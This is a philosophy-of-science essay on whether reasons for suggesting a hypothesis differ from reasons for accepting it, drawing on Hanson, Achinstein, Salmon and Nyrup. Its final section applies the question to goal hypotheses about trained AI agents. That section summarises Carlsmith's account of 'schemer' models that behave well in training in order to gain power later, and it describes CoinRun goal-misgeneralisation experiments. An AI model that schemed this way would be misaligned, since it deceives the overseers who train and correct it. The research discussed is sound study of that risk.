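Kepler began his own search for a law of refraction by assuming that, in a diagram of a bent ray, the ratio between some two lines stays the same whatever the angle. He tried eleven versions of this idea and rejected them all, either by geometry or by comparison with the table. He overlooked the right ratio, which was in his diagram. Heeffer has written a program that generates the possible ratios from Kepler's assumption. If both lines must start from the same point, only nine simple ratios need to be checked.

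This is better evidence for Hanson than BACON's success with the imaginary planets. Heeffer rejects the BACON team's claim that scientists find laws by generalising from data, but accepts Simon's view of discovery as a search. In the case of refraction, a searcher who knows the type of hypothesis knows what to list, and the rest is routine. Kepler had good reason to suggest the type, and according to Heeffer, it would have led him to the law if he had been more thorough. The type owed a good deal to medieval writers on optics, who had learned to split a ray into components at right angles.

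Heeffer's argument is weaker when he concludes that Kepler cannot have found the third law by generalising from data. Kepler had had the necessary figures for seventeen years. He recorded that the idea came to him on 8 March 1618, that he rejected it after a faulty calculation, and that he returned to it on 15 May. *Harmonices mundi* contains many attempts to match musical and geometrical proportions to the planets, so Kepler may well have started from a proportion and tested it against the figures. But Heeffer admits that nobody knows exactly how Kepler came to the idea.

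Hanson must therefore accept that his schema generates nothing, but he can defend it. He had already given up describing how ideas arrive, and his reasons for suggesting a type of hypothesis can still guide people who are looking for a particular one. However, he has no account of where new types come from, which many readers would expect from a logic of discovery.

### A good mood and a Nobel prize

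Even if we accept that someone else must supply the hypothesis, the 1958 schema still concludes that there is reason to think it true. Achinstein (1987) gave a counterexample in *Scientific Discovery and Maxwell's Kinetic Theory*. He is happy about news he has just received, and he would be happy as a matter of course if the news were that he had won the Nobel Prize in Literature. But his happiness is no reason to think that he has won.

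A hypothesis does not gain support just by explaining more facts. Achinstein gave a way to construct a hypothesis that explains any number of them. One could suppose that some absurd thing, X, exists and that, if it exists, it makes the sky blue, the grass green and the sea salty. If this were true, it would explain all three facts, but they give us no reason to believe that X exists.

Hanson could reject the recipe because it supplies no pattern that makes the facts intelligible. But this does not rule out the Nobel hypothesis, which gives an intelligible account of the good mood and does not assume the happiness it is meant to explain. That hypothesis is flawed because it is wildly improbable, and neither of Hanson's conditions concerns probability.

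Achinstein therefore added a condition that does. Let *h* be the hypothesis, *O* the observed facts and *b* the background information. The fact that *h* would correctly explain *O* is some reason to think *h* true only if

*p*(*h* | *O* and *b*) > *k*

The probability of *h*, given the observations and the background information, must be above some threshold *k*, to which Achinstein did not give a value. The Nobel hypothesis falls below any sensible threshold, because philosophers rarely win the prize and Achinstein knew the limits of his own literary talent.

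A defender of Hanson might say that the good mood is still a reason, though a very weak one. Suppose that one piece of news in a billion tells its recipient that he has won a Nobel prize, and that one piece in five makes its recipient happy. Learning that Achinstein is happy then raises the probability that he has won from one in a billion to five in a billion. But it also multiplies by five the probability of every other piece of news that would be certain to make him happy, such as a friend's recovery from an illness. The hypotheses stay in the same order of probability. So even if explaining a fact always gives a hypothesis some support, it cannot favour one of these hypotheses over another, and a person deciding which to propose has to rely on what he already knew.

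### Maxwell's spherical molecules

Achinstein's threshold is for believing a hypothesis, and he thought people could consider one that had not passed it. His main example was an 1860 paper by the Scottish physicist James Clerk Maxwell. Maxwell assumed that a gas consists of tiny particles in rapid motion that obey Newton's laws and move faster when the gas is hotter. He also assumed that the particles are perfectly elastic spheres that travel in straight lines and exert forces on each other only when they collide.

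Maxwell had some evidence for the general picture, apart from its ability to explain how gases behave. Heat can cross the space between two bodies as radiation, which he took to be motion of some kind. He thought only motion could cause motion, and a hot body as a whole can stay still, so he concluded that parts of it too small to see must be moving. Newton's laws had also worked well for other moving systems, especially in astronomy.

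None of this supports the more specific assumptions. Particles that carry heat and obey Newton's laws could have any shape. They could spin on the spot, as James Joule had suggested in 1847, or act on one another at a distance. Achinstein denied that the simplicity of Maxwell's assumptions made them more likely. If a man takes the same walk every night and we know nothing about his route, the fact that a straight line has a simpler equation than an ellipse is no reason to think he walks in a straight line.

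Achinstein concluded that Maxwell had no reason to think that molecules were spherical, but a good reason to consider the hypothesis. If gases consist of three-dimensional particles, the theory raises the question of what shape they have. An answer is worth considering if it satisfies what Achinstein called appropriate instructions for the question. These might require the answer to be general, simple, consistent with known laws, or easy to calculate with. Maxwell wanted to develop the theory mathematically, and he could calculate with spheres that interact only on contact. He also knew of no evidence against spherical molecules, whereas Achinstein had plenty of evidence against his having won a Nobel prize.

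Achinstein compared Maxwell to a detective who has cleared all but ten suspects and picks one to investigate, without guessing that this one is guilty. The comparison is not quite fair, because clearing the others has given each remaining suspect perhaps one chance in ten of being guilty, which is some reason to suspect them. Maxwell had not ruled out the other shapes. Achinstein's account also relies heavily on the word "appropriate", and he accepted that what counts as appropriate depends on what the scientists of the time know and want. But he seems right in his central claim that ease of calculation is a reason to try the hypothesis that molecules are round but has no bearing on whether they are.

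Hanson's later schema concludes only that a type of hypothesis is worth elaborating. Achinstein noticed that Hanson sometimes drew this weaker conclusion, and argued that explaining the facts is neither sufficient nor necessary for it. It isn't sufficient because the Nobel hypothesis would explain the facts but isn't worth elaborating. To show that it isn't necessary, he used another of Maxwell's assumptions, that a molecule's speed in one direction is independent of its speed in the directions at right angles to it. Maxwell used this to work out how speeds are distributed among the molecules of a gas, but there were no measurements of those speeds for it to explain until the 1920s.

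Achinstein also argued that a hypothesis can be worth considering even when it conflicts with the facts. Maxwell's theory implied that a gas's viscosity, its resistance to flow, rises with the square root of the absolute temperature. Observed viscosity rises in proportion to the absolute temperature, so doubling the temperature should double the viscosity, but the theory gives an increase of about 41%. Even someone who knew this might have found Maxwell's explanation of viscosity worth developing.

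Hanson cannot answer the objection that explanation is no reason for belief as long as he keeps his 1958 conclusion. He could add Achinstein's threshold, but then background probability would decide which explanations count, and a reason for suggesting a hypothesis would look much like a modest reason for accepting it. Or he could keep the weaker conclusion and let considerations such as ease of calculation count alongside explanation. His reasons for suggesting a hypothesis would then differ in kind from reasons for accepting it, since the convenience of treating molecules as spheres could not show that they are spheres.

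That would require Hanson to give up his guarded distinction. Under it, a reason for suggesting a type of hypothesis is a reason to expect the successful hypothesis to be of that type. Maxwell had no such expectation about spheres. In his second major paper on gases, he dropped them and treated molecules as small bodies that repel one another at a distance.

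## The objection that reasons for suggesting are weak reasons for accepting

Maxwell could try spherical molecules without thinking them more likely than other shapes, but few of the reasons on Hanson's list work like this. An astronomer who tries an ellipse for Jupiter because Mars moves in one presumably thinks the resemblance makes an elliptical orbit more probable. If so, her reason for suggesting the ellipse is also a reason for accepting it, though too weak to justify acceptance by itself. If all reasons for suggesting are like hers, the two sorts of reason differ only in strength, as Herbert Feigl believed. Reichenbach had come close to this view in 1938, twenty years before Hanson's first paper on the subject.

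### Support before any test

In 1936 the American philosopher Ernest Nagel criticised Reichenbach's theory of induction on the grounds that physicists do not discuss how probable their theories are and often choose them partly for aesthetic reasons. In a reply published two years later, which Nyrup quotes, Reichenbach argued that even before a theory is tested there must be facts on which it is based, and "a net of inductive relations leading from the facts to the theory". Without these, he argued, nobody could seriously maintain the theory.

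In *Experience and Prediction*, published the same year, Reichenbach applied this idea to Einstein. He argued that Einstein's theory of gravitation was a great discovery even before astronomers had confirmed it, because Einstein saw, as his predecessors had not, that "the known facts indicate such a theory". He also held that if physicists were rational to propose a theory by appealing to natural hypotheses or the harmony of nature, a philosopher should be able to reconstruct an inductive argument for it from facts already known.

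Hanson added his bracketed words about reasons for suggesting hypotheses to a remark on the same page as the passage about Einstein. Reichenbach excluded the way Einstein found his theory, but he thought Einstein had good reasons for the theory before it was tested and that philosophers could say what those reasons were.

Reichenbach and Hanson agreed that there are reasons for suggesting a hypothesis. Reichenbach, though, considered them ordinary inductive support, the same kind a theory gains by passing a test, so he thought they needed no logic of their own. He did not apply this view consistently. In his 1944 book on quantum mechanics, he accepted that Schrödinger's analogies could make a hypothesis plausible, but held that the theory's support came only from its empirical success. If "plausible" means "probable", the analogies also supported the theory, even if only slightly.

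### Plausibility as a separate stage

Salmon, a former student of Reichenbach's, admitted in his 1967 reply to Hanson that simply denying that there is a logic of discovery was "a very disappointing" answer. If logic applied only to finished theories, it would be useful for the "dissection of scientific corpses" but have no role in the growth of science.

To solve this, Salmon separated three things: thinking of a hypothesis, considering whether it is plausible, and testing it. Between thinking of a hypothesis and accepting it, a scientist has to decide whether it deserves a test. Salmon agreed with Hanson that this decision can be reasonable or unreasonable, but complained that Hanson sometimes confused it with thinking of the hypothesis. He left the study of how scientists think of hypotheses to psychology, and treated plausibility as part of the logic of justification by identifying it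 with prior probability.

How Semmelweis came to think of corpses is a psychological question. Kolletschka's illness made his hypothesis plausible, and the fall in deaths after doctors began washing their hands confirmed it. On Salmon's view, both facts raised the probability of the hypothesis, but by different amounts, and Semmelweis learned of them at different times.

Kordig (1978), in *Discovery and Justification*, similarly distinguished initial thinking, plausibility and acceptability. He thought the usual contrast between discovery and justification was confused, because a real discovery is well established and therefore justified. This fits common usage, since people say that Le Verrier discovered Neptune but only proposed Vulcan, although he reasoned in much the same way about both.

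According to Kordig, nobody needs a good reason to think of a hypothesis, but a hypothesis needs good reasons to be plausible, and more of them to be acceptable. He found "no fundamental difference" between the reasons relevant to plausibility and those relevant to acceptability. The good reasons that make a hypothesis plausible before a test still support it afterwards. Nyrup points out that Kordig, unlike Salmon, did not identify plausibility with prior probability or acceptability with probability. The objection to Hanson therefore does not require assigning probabilities to hypotheses, though doing so makes the objection easier to examine.

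### How the two sorts of reason combine

Bayes' theorem, a basic result of probability theory, tells us how much a piece of evidence should change the probability of a hypothesis. It is simplest when we state probabilities as odds. A hypothesis with a probability of 10% has odds of 1 to 9, because it is nine times as likely to be false as true. Let *H* be the hypothesis and *E* the evidence, and read the upright bar as "given":

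*P*(*H* | *E*) / *P*(not-*H* | *E*) = [*P*(*H*) / *P*(not-*H*)] × [*P*(*E* | *H*) / *P*(*E* | not-*H*)]

The left-hand side gives the odds of the hypothesis after learning the evidence. These equal the earlier odds multiplied by the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. A ratio above 1 supports the hypothesis, and a ratio below 1 counts against it.

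Suppose an astronomer initially thinks there is a 10% probability that Jupiter's orbit is elliptical. She then learns that Mars has an elliptical orbit, which she judges six times as probable if Jupiter has one too as if it does not. Later she finds that the ellipse fits observations of Jupiter that are accurate enough to test it, and she judges this fit thirty times as probable if the ellipse is right as if it is wrong.

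| What she has learned | Likelihood ratio | Odds for the ellipse | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | – | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| Mars moves in an ellipse | 6 | 2 to 3 | 40% |
| The ellipse fits Jupiter's positions | 30 | 20 to 1 | 95% |

In Hanson's terms, the resemblance to Mars is a reason for suggesting the ellipse, and the fit with Jupiter's positions is a reason for accepting it. Both are multipliers in the calculation, so she would have reached the same 95% if she had learned about Jupiter's positions before the resemblance to Mars. Without the resemblance, the test would have brought her only to 77%, so the resemblance contributes to her final confidence.

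Hanson claimed that reasons for suggesting a hypothesis could never establish it by themselves. The calculation makes this doubtful, because two independent resemblances, each with a likelihood ratio of 6, would multiply the odds by 36, which is more than the test does. If no number of resemblances would ever be enough, it can't be because resemblances are the wrong kind of reason.

Hanson could reply that resemblances between planets are rarely independent. They may all bear on Jupiter's orbit in the same way, by making it more likely that one cause moves both planets. Suppose the astronomer thinks Jupiter has a 90% chance of an elliptical orbit if this cause exists, and a much lower chance if it doesn't. Further resemblances can then make her surer of the common cause, but they cannot raise the probability of the ellipse above 90%. Observations of Jupiter itself can raise it further, so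 if she requires 95% before she accepts a hypothesis, she will have to observe Jupiter, as Hanson said.

This explains well why his claim seems right about Kepler's time. But the limit comes from how little astronomers then knew about the cause, and it rises as they learn more. An astronomer today who hears of a new asteroid between Mars and Jupiter accepts that it moves very nearly in an ellipse before anyone has worked out its orbit. She relies on its resemblance to thousands of other bodies and on a well-tested law of gravity. Hanson thought reasons of this kind could only suggest a hypothesis, but here they are enough to accept one.

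A more serious difficulty for Salmon's version is estimating the denominator of the likelihood ratio, *P*(*E* | not-*H*). "Not-*H*" covers every alternative to the hypothesis, including those nobody has thought of. To estimate how probable Mercury's extra motion was if there was no unseen matter near the Sun, an astronomer in 1900 would have had to allow for general relativity, fifteen years before it existed. In practice, people compare a hypothesis with the rivals they know about and guess at the rest. When someone thinks of a good new rival, they have to revise their probabilities even without new evidence. The precise figures in examples like Jupiter's are therefore misleading, but a resemblance can still be weak evidence even if nobody can calculate its exact strength.

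*Abductive Reasoning in Science* (Dellsén 2024) gives the objection some further support. Dellsén uses "abductive reasoning" to mean judging theories at least partly by how well they would explain the data if true. He suggests that it is a collection of strategies for approximating probabilistic reasoning, and that how much it requires depends on the conclusion. Deciding which theory to investigate further requires little, but reaching fairly high confidence that a theory is true requires a great deal of evidence and time, and may prove impossible. On this account, scientists use the same sort of reasoning before and after tests, but apply a lower or higher standard.

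In *A Material Theory of Abduction*, Aizawa (2026) argues that scientists sometimes confirm hypotheses by abductive reasoning, assuming that if a hypothesis explains some evidence, that is some reason to believe it. His example is Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley's hypothesis that sodium ions flowing into a nerve fibre produce the initial rise of the electrical pulse that travels along it. On Aizawa's reading, they supported this hypothesis by what it explained. He says only that *some* explanations provide such reasons, so his view avoids Achinstein's counterexample of the good mood and the Nobel prize. If he is right, the same argument that Hanson took as a reason for suggesting a hypothesis can sometimes be a reason for believing it.

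Hanson made himself vulnerable to the objection by relying on the track record of analogies and similar considerations, because a reliable guide to which hypotheses will succeed is evidence about which are true. Nyrup concludes that Hanson and Salmon both adopted Reichenbach's assumption that the reasons for working on a theory are weak reasons for accepting it. That assumption is hard to reconcile with Hanson's claim that reasons for suggesting and reasons for accepting differ in type, and it leaves him with little reply to Feigl.

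### Believing in a type but in none of its members

Hanson's best defence within these terms is his later appeal to types of hypothesis. Suppose that before Kepler compared the circle with the observations, he gave it a probability of 50%, gave 1.5% to each of twenty curves that come in at the sides, and left 20% for anything else. If the circle then fails its test, and its failure is equally probable on all the other hypotheses, their probabilities all double.

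| Hypothesis | Before the circle fails | After the circle fails |
|---|---|---|
| The circle | 50% | 0% |
| Each of the twenty curves | 1.5% | 3% |
| One or other of the twenty curves | 30% | 60% |
| Anything else | 20% | 40% |

Kepler now has good reason to work on curves that come in at the sides, since the orbit is more likely than not to be one of them. But he would be foolish to believe in any one curve, because each has only a 3% chance of being right. This seems to be the contrast that Hanson's guarded distinction was meant to capture.

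Feigl could answer that Kepler does have a reason for accepting a hypothesis, namely that the orbit is one of these twenty curves. The circle's failure has raised the probability of that hypothesis from 30% to 60%. A few more observations might raise it to 95%, and Kepler could then accept it in the ordinary way while remaining unsure which curve is right. The contrast is between a general claim and a specific one. The same evidence supports both, but the general claim is more probable because it can be true in more ways.

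Hanson could point out that a reason for accepting the type need not be even a weak reason for accepting each of its members. Suppose Kepler now measures roughly how far the orbit comes in, and the result fits ten of the twenty curves and rules out the other ten. Suppose also that this result is four times as probable on any of the ten surviving curves as on "anything else". The probability of the type then rises from 60% to 75%, and that of each surviving curve from 3% to 7.5%, while that of each of the other ten falls to zero. The measurement is evidence for the type and conclusive evidence against half its members. Kepler's real measurements were somewhat like this, since they favoured an orbit inside the circle but were evidence against one as narrow as his egg.

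This corrects a careless version of the objection, according to which any reason for suggesting a type of hypothesis is a weak reason for accepting whichever hypothesis of that type someone proposes. The correction does not help Hanson much, because the measurement is still a reason for accepting the type.

The appeal to types does show that probability is a poor guide to what is worth working on. "The orbit is some closed curve" is more probable than "the orbit is one of these twenty curves", because it includes all twenty and many others. But it would give Kepler almost no help in deciding what to calculate next. If he needs a month to check each curve, he can check all twenty in under two years, but he could never check every closed curve. So he has more reason to work on the less probable type. This would be impossible if reasons for working on a hypothesis were only weaker versions of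 reasons for accepting it.

### Worth testing or worth believing

To propose a hypothesis for testing is to recommend an action. Whether the action is sensible depends partly on how likely the hypothesis is to be true, but also on what resources the work would take and what anyone would gain from it. Nyrup reports that Larry Laudan and Martin Curd both made this reply to the objection in 1980. Laudan argued that there is a "context of pursuit" between having an idea and accepting it. He agreed with Salmon that Hanson's reasons concern which hypotheses are worth pursuing, but denied that they must therefore be reasons for acceptance. Curd likewise thought that the important question before a test is whether a hypothesis deserves to be pursued, and that its prior probability does not settle this.

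Nyrup develops this reply at length. He takes accepting a hypothesis to mean being willing to rely on it as a premise in further reasoning, with some commitment to how well it fits the world. Someone who pursues a hypothesis makes no such commitment and usually wants to find out whether one would be reasonable. Nyrup bases his account on what Peirce called the *economy of research*, the question of how to learn the most from limited time and money.

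An invented example shows that the more probable of two hypotheses may not be the one more worth pursuing. A laboratory is considering two hypotheses about different problems and could settle each with a test. The result is worth 100 units to the laboratory if the hypothesis is true and nothing if it is false. The tests cost very different amounts.

| | Hypothesis A | Hypothesis B |
|---|---|---|
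| Probability of being true | 0.6 | 0.05 |
| Value if true | 100 | 100 |
| Expected value of the result | 60 | 5 |
| Cost of the test | 70 | 1 |
| Expected net gain | −10 | +4 |

The laboratory should test hypothesis B, even though hypothesis A is twelve times as probable and the scientists think the test of B has a 95% chance of failing. They don't need to believe B, or even find it plausible, to have good reason to test it.

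Probability still matters in this example. If new evidence raised A's probability to 0.75, the expected gain from testing it would be +5, and A would be slightly the better choice. But a cheaper instrument could also make A the better choice, by reducing the cost of testing it from 70 to 50 and so raising the expected gain to +10. The instrument gives the laboratory a good reason to pursue A but no reason to believe it. Dellsén treats the choice of what to investigate as a modest conclusion about probability, but no such conclusion could explain why the price of an instrument matters.

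The example assumes that the value of knowledge and the cost of finding it can be measured in the same units. Nyrup doubts that they always can, and suggests treating the cost as a limit on what people can do. This can change which hypothesis should be tested. Suppose the laboratory has 70 units that it must spend on research. If A and B are the only hypotheses available, it should test A, because an expected value of 60 is better than 5. If it has thirteen unrelated hypotheses like B, it should test those instead, since together they have an expected value of 65 and cost only 13. So whether a hypothesis is worth pursuing depends on what else there is to pursue, but whether it is worth accepting does not, although that may depend on which rivals explain the same evidence.

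### When a doubt is a reason to investigate

Hypothesis B has a low probability, but the laboratory would still be more eager to test it if it were more likely to be true. Sometimes even this is not so, because a result can also be valuable if it shows that a hypothesis is false. Nyrup models the decision by considering what a scientist stands to gain or lose by accepting, rejecting or remaining undecided about a hypothesis, depending on whether it is true. Costs apart, the expected gain from investigating it has this form:

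expected gain = *p* × *T* + (1 − *p*) × *F*

Here *p* is the probability of the hypothesis, *T* is the expected yield of the investigation if the hypothesis is true, and *F* is the expected yield if the hypothesis is false. Both *T* and *F* allow for the chance that the investigation is inconclusive or misleading. A higher *p* makes the hypothesis more worth investigating only if *T* is greater than *F*.

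Suppose that a test never misleads, and that it has a 10% chance of confirming the hypothesis if it is true and a 90% chance of exposing it if it is false. If learning that the hypothesis is true would be worth 100 and learning that it is false would be worth 40, then *T* is 10 and *F* is 36. The expected gain is 20.4 if the hypothesis has a probability of 0.6, but 34.7 if its probability is only 0.05. Evidence *against* the hypothesis would therefore be a reason for investigating it.

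Peirce had noticed that a reason to test a hypothesis need not be a reason to believe it. He advised taking up early any hypothesis that is easy to test and can be rejected quickly if false, and added that sometimes "the very fact that a hypothesis is improbable recommends it" for a trial. He compared inquiry to the game of twenty questions, in which a good question narrows the possibilities whatever the answer is. A player may ask whether the object is alive without having any opinion about it.

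Doubt can also be a reason for returning to a hypothesis that everyone already accepts. If physicists are certain of a law, they have little to learn by testing it again. If an experiment seems to conflict with the law, they have more reason to investigate it, even though they have less reason to believe it. This reason for investigating the law cannot be a weak reason for accepting it, because a reason for accepting a hypothesis cannot make it less likely to be true.

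A similar case arose in the 1980s, when certain experiments seemed to depart from Newton's law of gravity and physicists considered a "fifth force" with about a hundredth of the strength of gravity and a range of around a hundred metres. Nyrup relies on the account of Allan Franklin, a historian and philosopher of physics, who reports that by the end of 1990 physicists regarded the hypothesis as conclusively refuted. Some of them nevertheless carried on with the experiments. Their apparatus was already running, so continuing took few extra resources. They hoped to improve their techniques and to find out how strongly the results excluded other departures from Newton's law at short distances.

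One could say that these physicists were no longer pursuing the fifth force, but other hypotheses about gravity that they did find plausible. Nyrup replies that they found these plausible only in that no experiment had yet ruled them out. Countless hypotheses that nobody will ever test also meet this very low standard. The physicists chose these because they already had the equipment to test them.

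### Should a truth-seeker prefer the likelier theory?

The philosopher Philip Kitcher argued in 1990 that someone who wants true beliefs should pursue the better-supported theory, because working on a theory that is probably false is "likely to breed more falsehood". He thought working on a less likely theory makes sense only within a community, where somebody has to work on the alternatives in case the favoured theory fails. In his view, a scientist who does so is either sacrificing her own search for truth to the common good or hoping to become famous.

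Nyrup answers that a reliable test of a false hypothesis will probably yield a truth, namely that the hypothesis is false. Scientists may also have little left to learn from a well-supported theory, while a new and doubtful one raises many questions that nobody has tried to answer. Kitcher's worry is more reasonable when scientists use a doubtful theory to solve other problems, since its errors may then affect their results. Kepler ran this risk when he used the area rule to find the shape of Mars's orbit.

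Nineteenth-century chemists often distinguished pursuing a theory from accepting it, and many who worked on John Dalton's atomic theory were reluctant to accept it. The Swedish chemist Jacob Berzelius did extensive work on atomic weights while drawing attention to the theory's problems, and wrote that he wanted to lay all its difficulties open. He worked on the theory to find out whether chemists should accept it, which Kitcher's advice would have required him to know before he began.

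### How much of this belongs to Hanson

Laudan, Curd and Nyrup defend a difference in kind between two decisions, but Hanson did not argue for it in this way. He said that a reason for suggesting a hypothesis makes it a plausible conjecture, and a hypothesis does not become plausible because testing it takes few resources. He did not list time, money or equipment among his reasons. He came closest to their argument in his later schema, but his guarded distinction again depended on what a scientist should expect to be true.

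Some of the reasons on Hanson's list can be reinterpreted as reasons to begin with one hypothesis rather than another. An analogy may make a hypothesis easier to work on. Nyrup argues that analogies sometimes let scientists transfer a well-understood way of building models to a new subject. His example is the liquid drop model, in which physicists treat the nucleus of an atom like a drop of liquid. Someone who adopts such a model can start from existing mathematics. A simple hypothesis may be quicker to refute than a complicated one. These would remain good reasons for choosing where to begin even if analogies and simplicity had no connection with truth.

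Reasons of this kind are practical, but they can still interest a philosopher of science, because a scientist can argue for them well or badly and other scientists can judge the argument. Braithwaite would perhaps have left them to laboratory administrators. The physicist Steven Weinberg wrote that he received about fifty new papers every week and had no choice but to judge that some of the ideas, perhaps most, were "not worth pursuing". If a colleague had asked him why one of the ideas deserved a test, "because it would take a day and settle the matter" would have been a good answer, and a different one from "because it is probably true".

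Davey makes a bolder claim on Hanson's behalf, that a conjecture can be epistemically reasonable, and not only an efficient use of time, even before anyone is justified in believing it. He rejects Popper's view that unconfirmed conjectures differ only psychologically, for example in how exciting they are. His example is a detective who supposes that a suspect is innocent to see whether the evidence then makes better sense. She may do this while thinking that the suspect is almost certainly guilty, so her supposition is not a faint belief in his innocence. If it proves fruitful, she may come to regard it as a reasonable hypothesis, though she still need not fully believe it.

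The detective example shows that supposing differs in kind from believing, but not that the *reasons* for each differ in kind. When the evidence falls into place, the detective presumably thinks the suspect is more likely to be innocent than before. Davey also admits that Peirce never gave a satisfactory account of what makes a conjecture reasonable, and that Hanson's historical sketches have less philosophical detail than one would like. He reads Peirce as saying that rational conjectures offer more satisfying, powerful and verifiable explanations. How easily someone can verify an explanation matters to the economy of research, however likely the explanation is to be true. But if a satisfying and powerful explanation is also more likely to be true, the objection still applies to that part of the account.

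In a later paper, *On Inferring Explanations and Inference to the Best Explanation*, Davey (2023) argues that some explanatory inferences directly justify belief. He calls these "immediate explanatory inferences" and thinks they often describe everyday and scientific reasoning better than the usual idea of choosing the best explanation. The two papers are compatible, since some explanations may justify belief while others only make a conjecture reasonable. But Davey then needs to say what separates the two cases. If the difference is only how well the evidence supports the explanation, he ends up accepting Kordig's view.

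The economy of research also fails to supply what Davey is looking for. Hypothesis B is worth testing, but nobody would call it an insight. When Kepler settled on the ellipse, he had much more than a curve that was easy to test, because his earlier failures had made some curves far more likely than others. Davey says Kepler had made the hypothesis reasonable, while Salmon would have said he had raised its prior probability.

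## What a reason for suggesting a goal hypothesis about an AI agent would be

Researchers who want to know what an AI agent is aiming at also have to choose which hypotheses to consider. An agent is a program that chooses one action after another, such as the moves in a video game. Developers often train agents by *reinforcement learning*, in which the program tries actions and receives a number called a reward when it does well. An algorithm then adjusts the program to make rewarded actions more likely. Nobody writes a goal into the program, so any claim about what outcome its behaviour is directed at is a *goal hypothesis*.

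Hanson wrote nothing about AI agents, so applying his distinction to AI researchers' arguments extends his work. The researchers don't themselves sort their arguments into reasons for suggesting and reasons for accepting a hypothesis, although Joe Carlsmith comes close when he asks why people privilege one hypothesis over others.

The problem arises because many goals fit the same behaviour. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) defines a "training-compatible goal set", which contains every goal consistent with the rewards an agent received in training. Some of these goals differ only trivially. Doubling every reward, for example, doesn't change which actions are best, so no experiment could tell the two versions apart. Other goals fit the training rewards equally well but would lead to different behaviour elsewhere, much as the two formulas that fitted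 BACON's three imaginary planets gave different predictions for a fourth. To tell such goals apart, an investigator has to create a new situation, and she needs some idea of the rival goals to choose it.

### Five types of goal hypothesis

Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, asked whether advanced AIs might behave well in training to gain power later. He distinguished several kinds of goal that a well-performing model might have, using the example of a model that earns reward by collecting gold coins. The first four types below follow his distinctions.

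| Type | What the agent pursues | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Intended goal | What the developers wanted | Gold coins |
| Proxy goal | Something that agreed with the intended goal in training | Round gold objects, if the only ones in training were coins |
| Reward itself | The reward signal, or something close to it | A high recorded score, however it comes about |
| Further goal served by looking well-behaved | Something that good behaviour now will help it achieve later | As many paperclips as possible, over all time |
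| No stable goal | Nothing that holds across situations | Coins in some places, a habit of moving right in others |

Carlsmith calls a model of the fourth type a *schemer* if it performs well in training in order to gain power for itself or other AIs. His version of the first type pursues whatever goal the reward specifies, which is the intended goal only if the developers chose the reward well. He leaves out the fifth type by assuming that the models he discusses have goals, and he admits that this assumption is not innocuous. A model can also mix these motives.

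### The agent that ran past the coin

The video game CoinRun is a simple example. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced it as a test of how well agents cope with unfamiliar levels. The agent controls a character that starts at the far left and has to avoid obstacles to reach a coin at the far right, and only the coin earns a reward.

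Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent for 200 million time steps on 100,000 computer-generated game levels, each with a coin at the right-hand end, next to a wall. They then tested it on levels where the coin was in a random place that the agent could reach. The agent still got through the levels competently, but it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end. The researchers called this *goal misgeneralisation*, meaning that an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal.

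The result fits Hanson's schema for types:

1. The agent skilfully avoids obstacles but runs past a coin in plain view.
2. This would not be surprising if it were pursuing something that had always accompanied the coin in training.
3. So there is good reason to elaborate hypotheses of the proxy-goal type, and to propose one that might explain its behaviour.

The result gives much less support to the other types. An agent that wanted the coin would have taken it, unless it could not recognise a coin away from the wall. An agent that wanted reward would also have taken it, unless it had somehow learned to expect the reward at the wall. A hidden long-term plan would not help explain the result, and the agent was unlikely to have one, since its network had no memory and worked from one image at a time. The agent's skill shows that its behaviour had not simply broken down, but it might have had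 only a habit of moving right.

"Go right", "reach the end" and "reach the wall" are all proxy goals that fit the agent's behaviour. Langosco and colleagues acknowledged this and wrote that for their purposes it was "enough to show that a plausible proxy objective exists". Their main claim was therefore about a type of hypothesis, and they could defend it without knowing which hypothesis of that type was correct.

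They then tested "reach the wall" by building levels with an end wall that the character could pass through. An agent heading for the wall should have stopped there or turned back. The agent went straight through all 114 times it reached the wall. "Go right" passed this test, and so did "reach the end" if it means getting as far right as possible. Separating the two would require a level that ran from right to left.

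The wall test also shows that a hypothesis can be worth pursuing whether or not it is likely. Someone who doubted that the agent was heading for the wall still had good reason to check, because the researchers could run the test on an agent they had already trained, whereas each new training run took about 30 hours on a graphics processor.

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed randomly in some levels. Doing this in just 2% of training levels made the agents much better at pursuing the coin when it was away from its usual place, and doing it more often helped further. This supports the explanation that the first agent had learned a proxy because nothing in training separated the proxy from the coin. It is less direct evidence about that agent's goal, because each training run produced a different agent.

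Even the agent that had always seen the coin at the end missed it less often than the researchers' baseline for an invisible coin, so "go right" may be slightly too simple a description of its behaviour.

### What later CoinRun experiments added

In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues repeated the experiment and also found that the agent usually ignored a coin in the middle of the level. But when they spread the coins over the rightmost fifth of each training level, the agent learned to find coins anywhere. It could have learned to search only that part of the level, which would have earned just as much reward in training.

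Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) compared a standard agent in *CoinRun* with a script that only moved right, choosing at random between running and jumping up or down. They tested both with the coin in random positions.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Script that always moves right | 55.50% |
| Standard agent | 59.13% |
| Agent pursuing the average of two candidate rewards | 65.42% |
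| Agent told which candidate was correct | 71.70% |

The standard agent beat the script by less than four percentage points, and may have done so just by avoiding obstacles. The researchers also saw it jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin visible behind it. The scores are not comparable with those of Langosco and colleagues, who used a different baseline.

The two better agents used an algorithm called ACE. It recorded the first 50 time steps of 50 test levels, without reward information, and compared them with what had earned reward in training. It then produced two hypotheses about the true reward, one corresponding to going right and the other to getting the coin. A person could choose between them by looking at two pictures.

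ACE is interesting because a program generated the candidates, which Hanson's schema cannot do. But the algorithm is proprietary, so outsiders cannot easily tell how much its designers built into it. The person's choice also settled what the developers wanted, not what an existing agent was pursuing.

### What training rewarded

An investigator can have reasons for suggesting a goal before seeing any odd behaviour. In CoinRun, going right always led to the coin in training, so going right was an obvious candidate for the agent's goal before anyone moved the coin. Langosco and colleagues expected agents to learn proxies that agreed with the intended goal in training and were easier to learn, for example because they involved simpler features or gave more frequent feedback.

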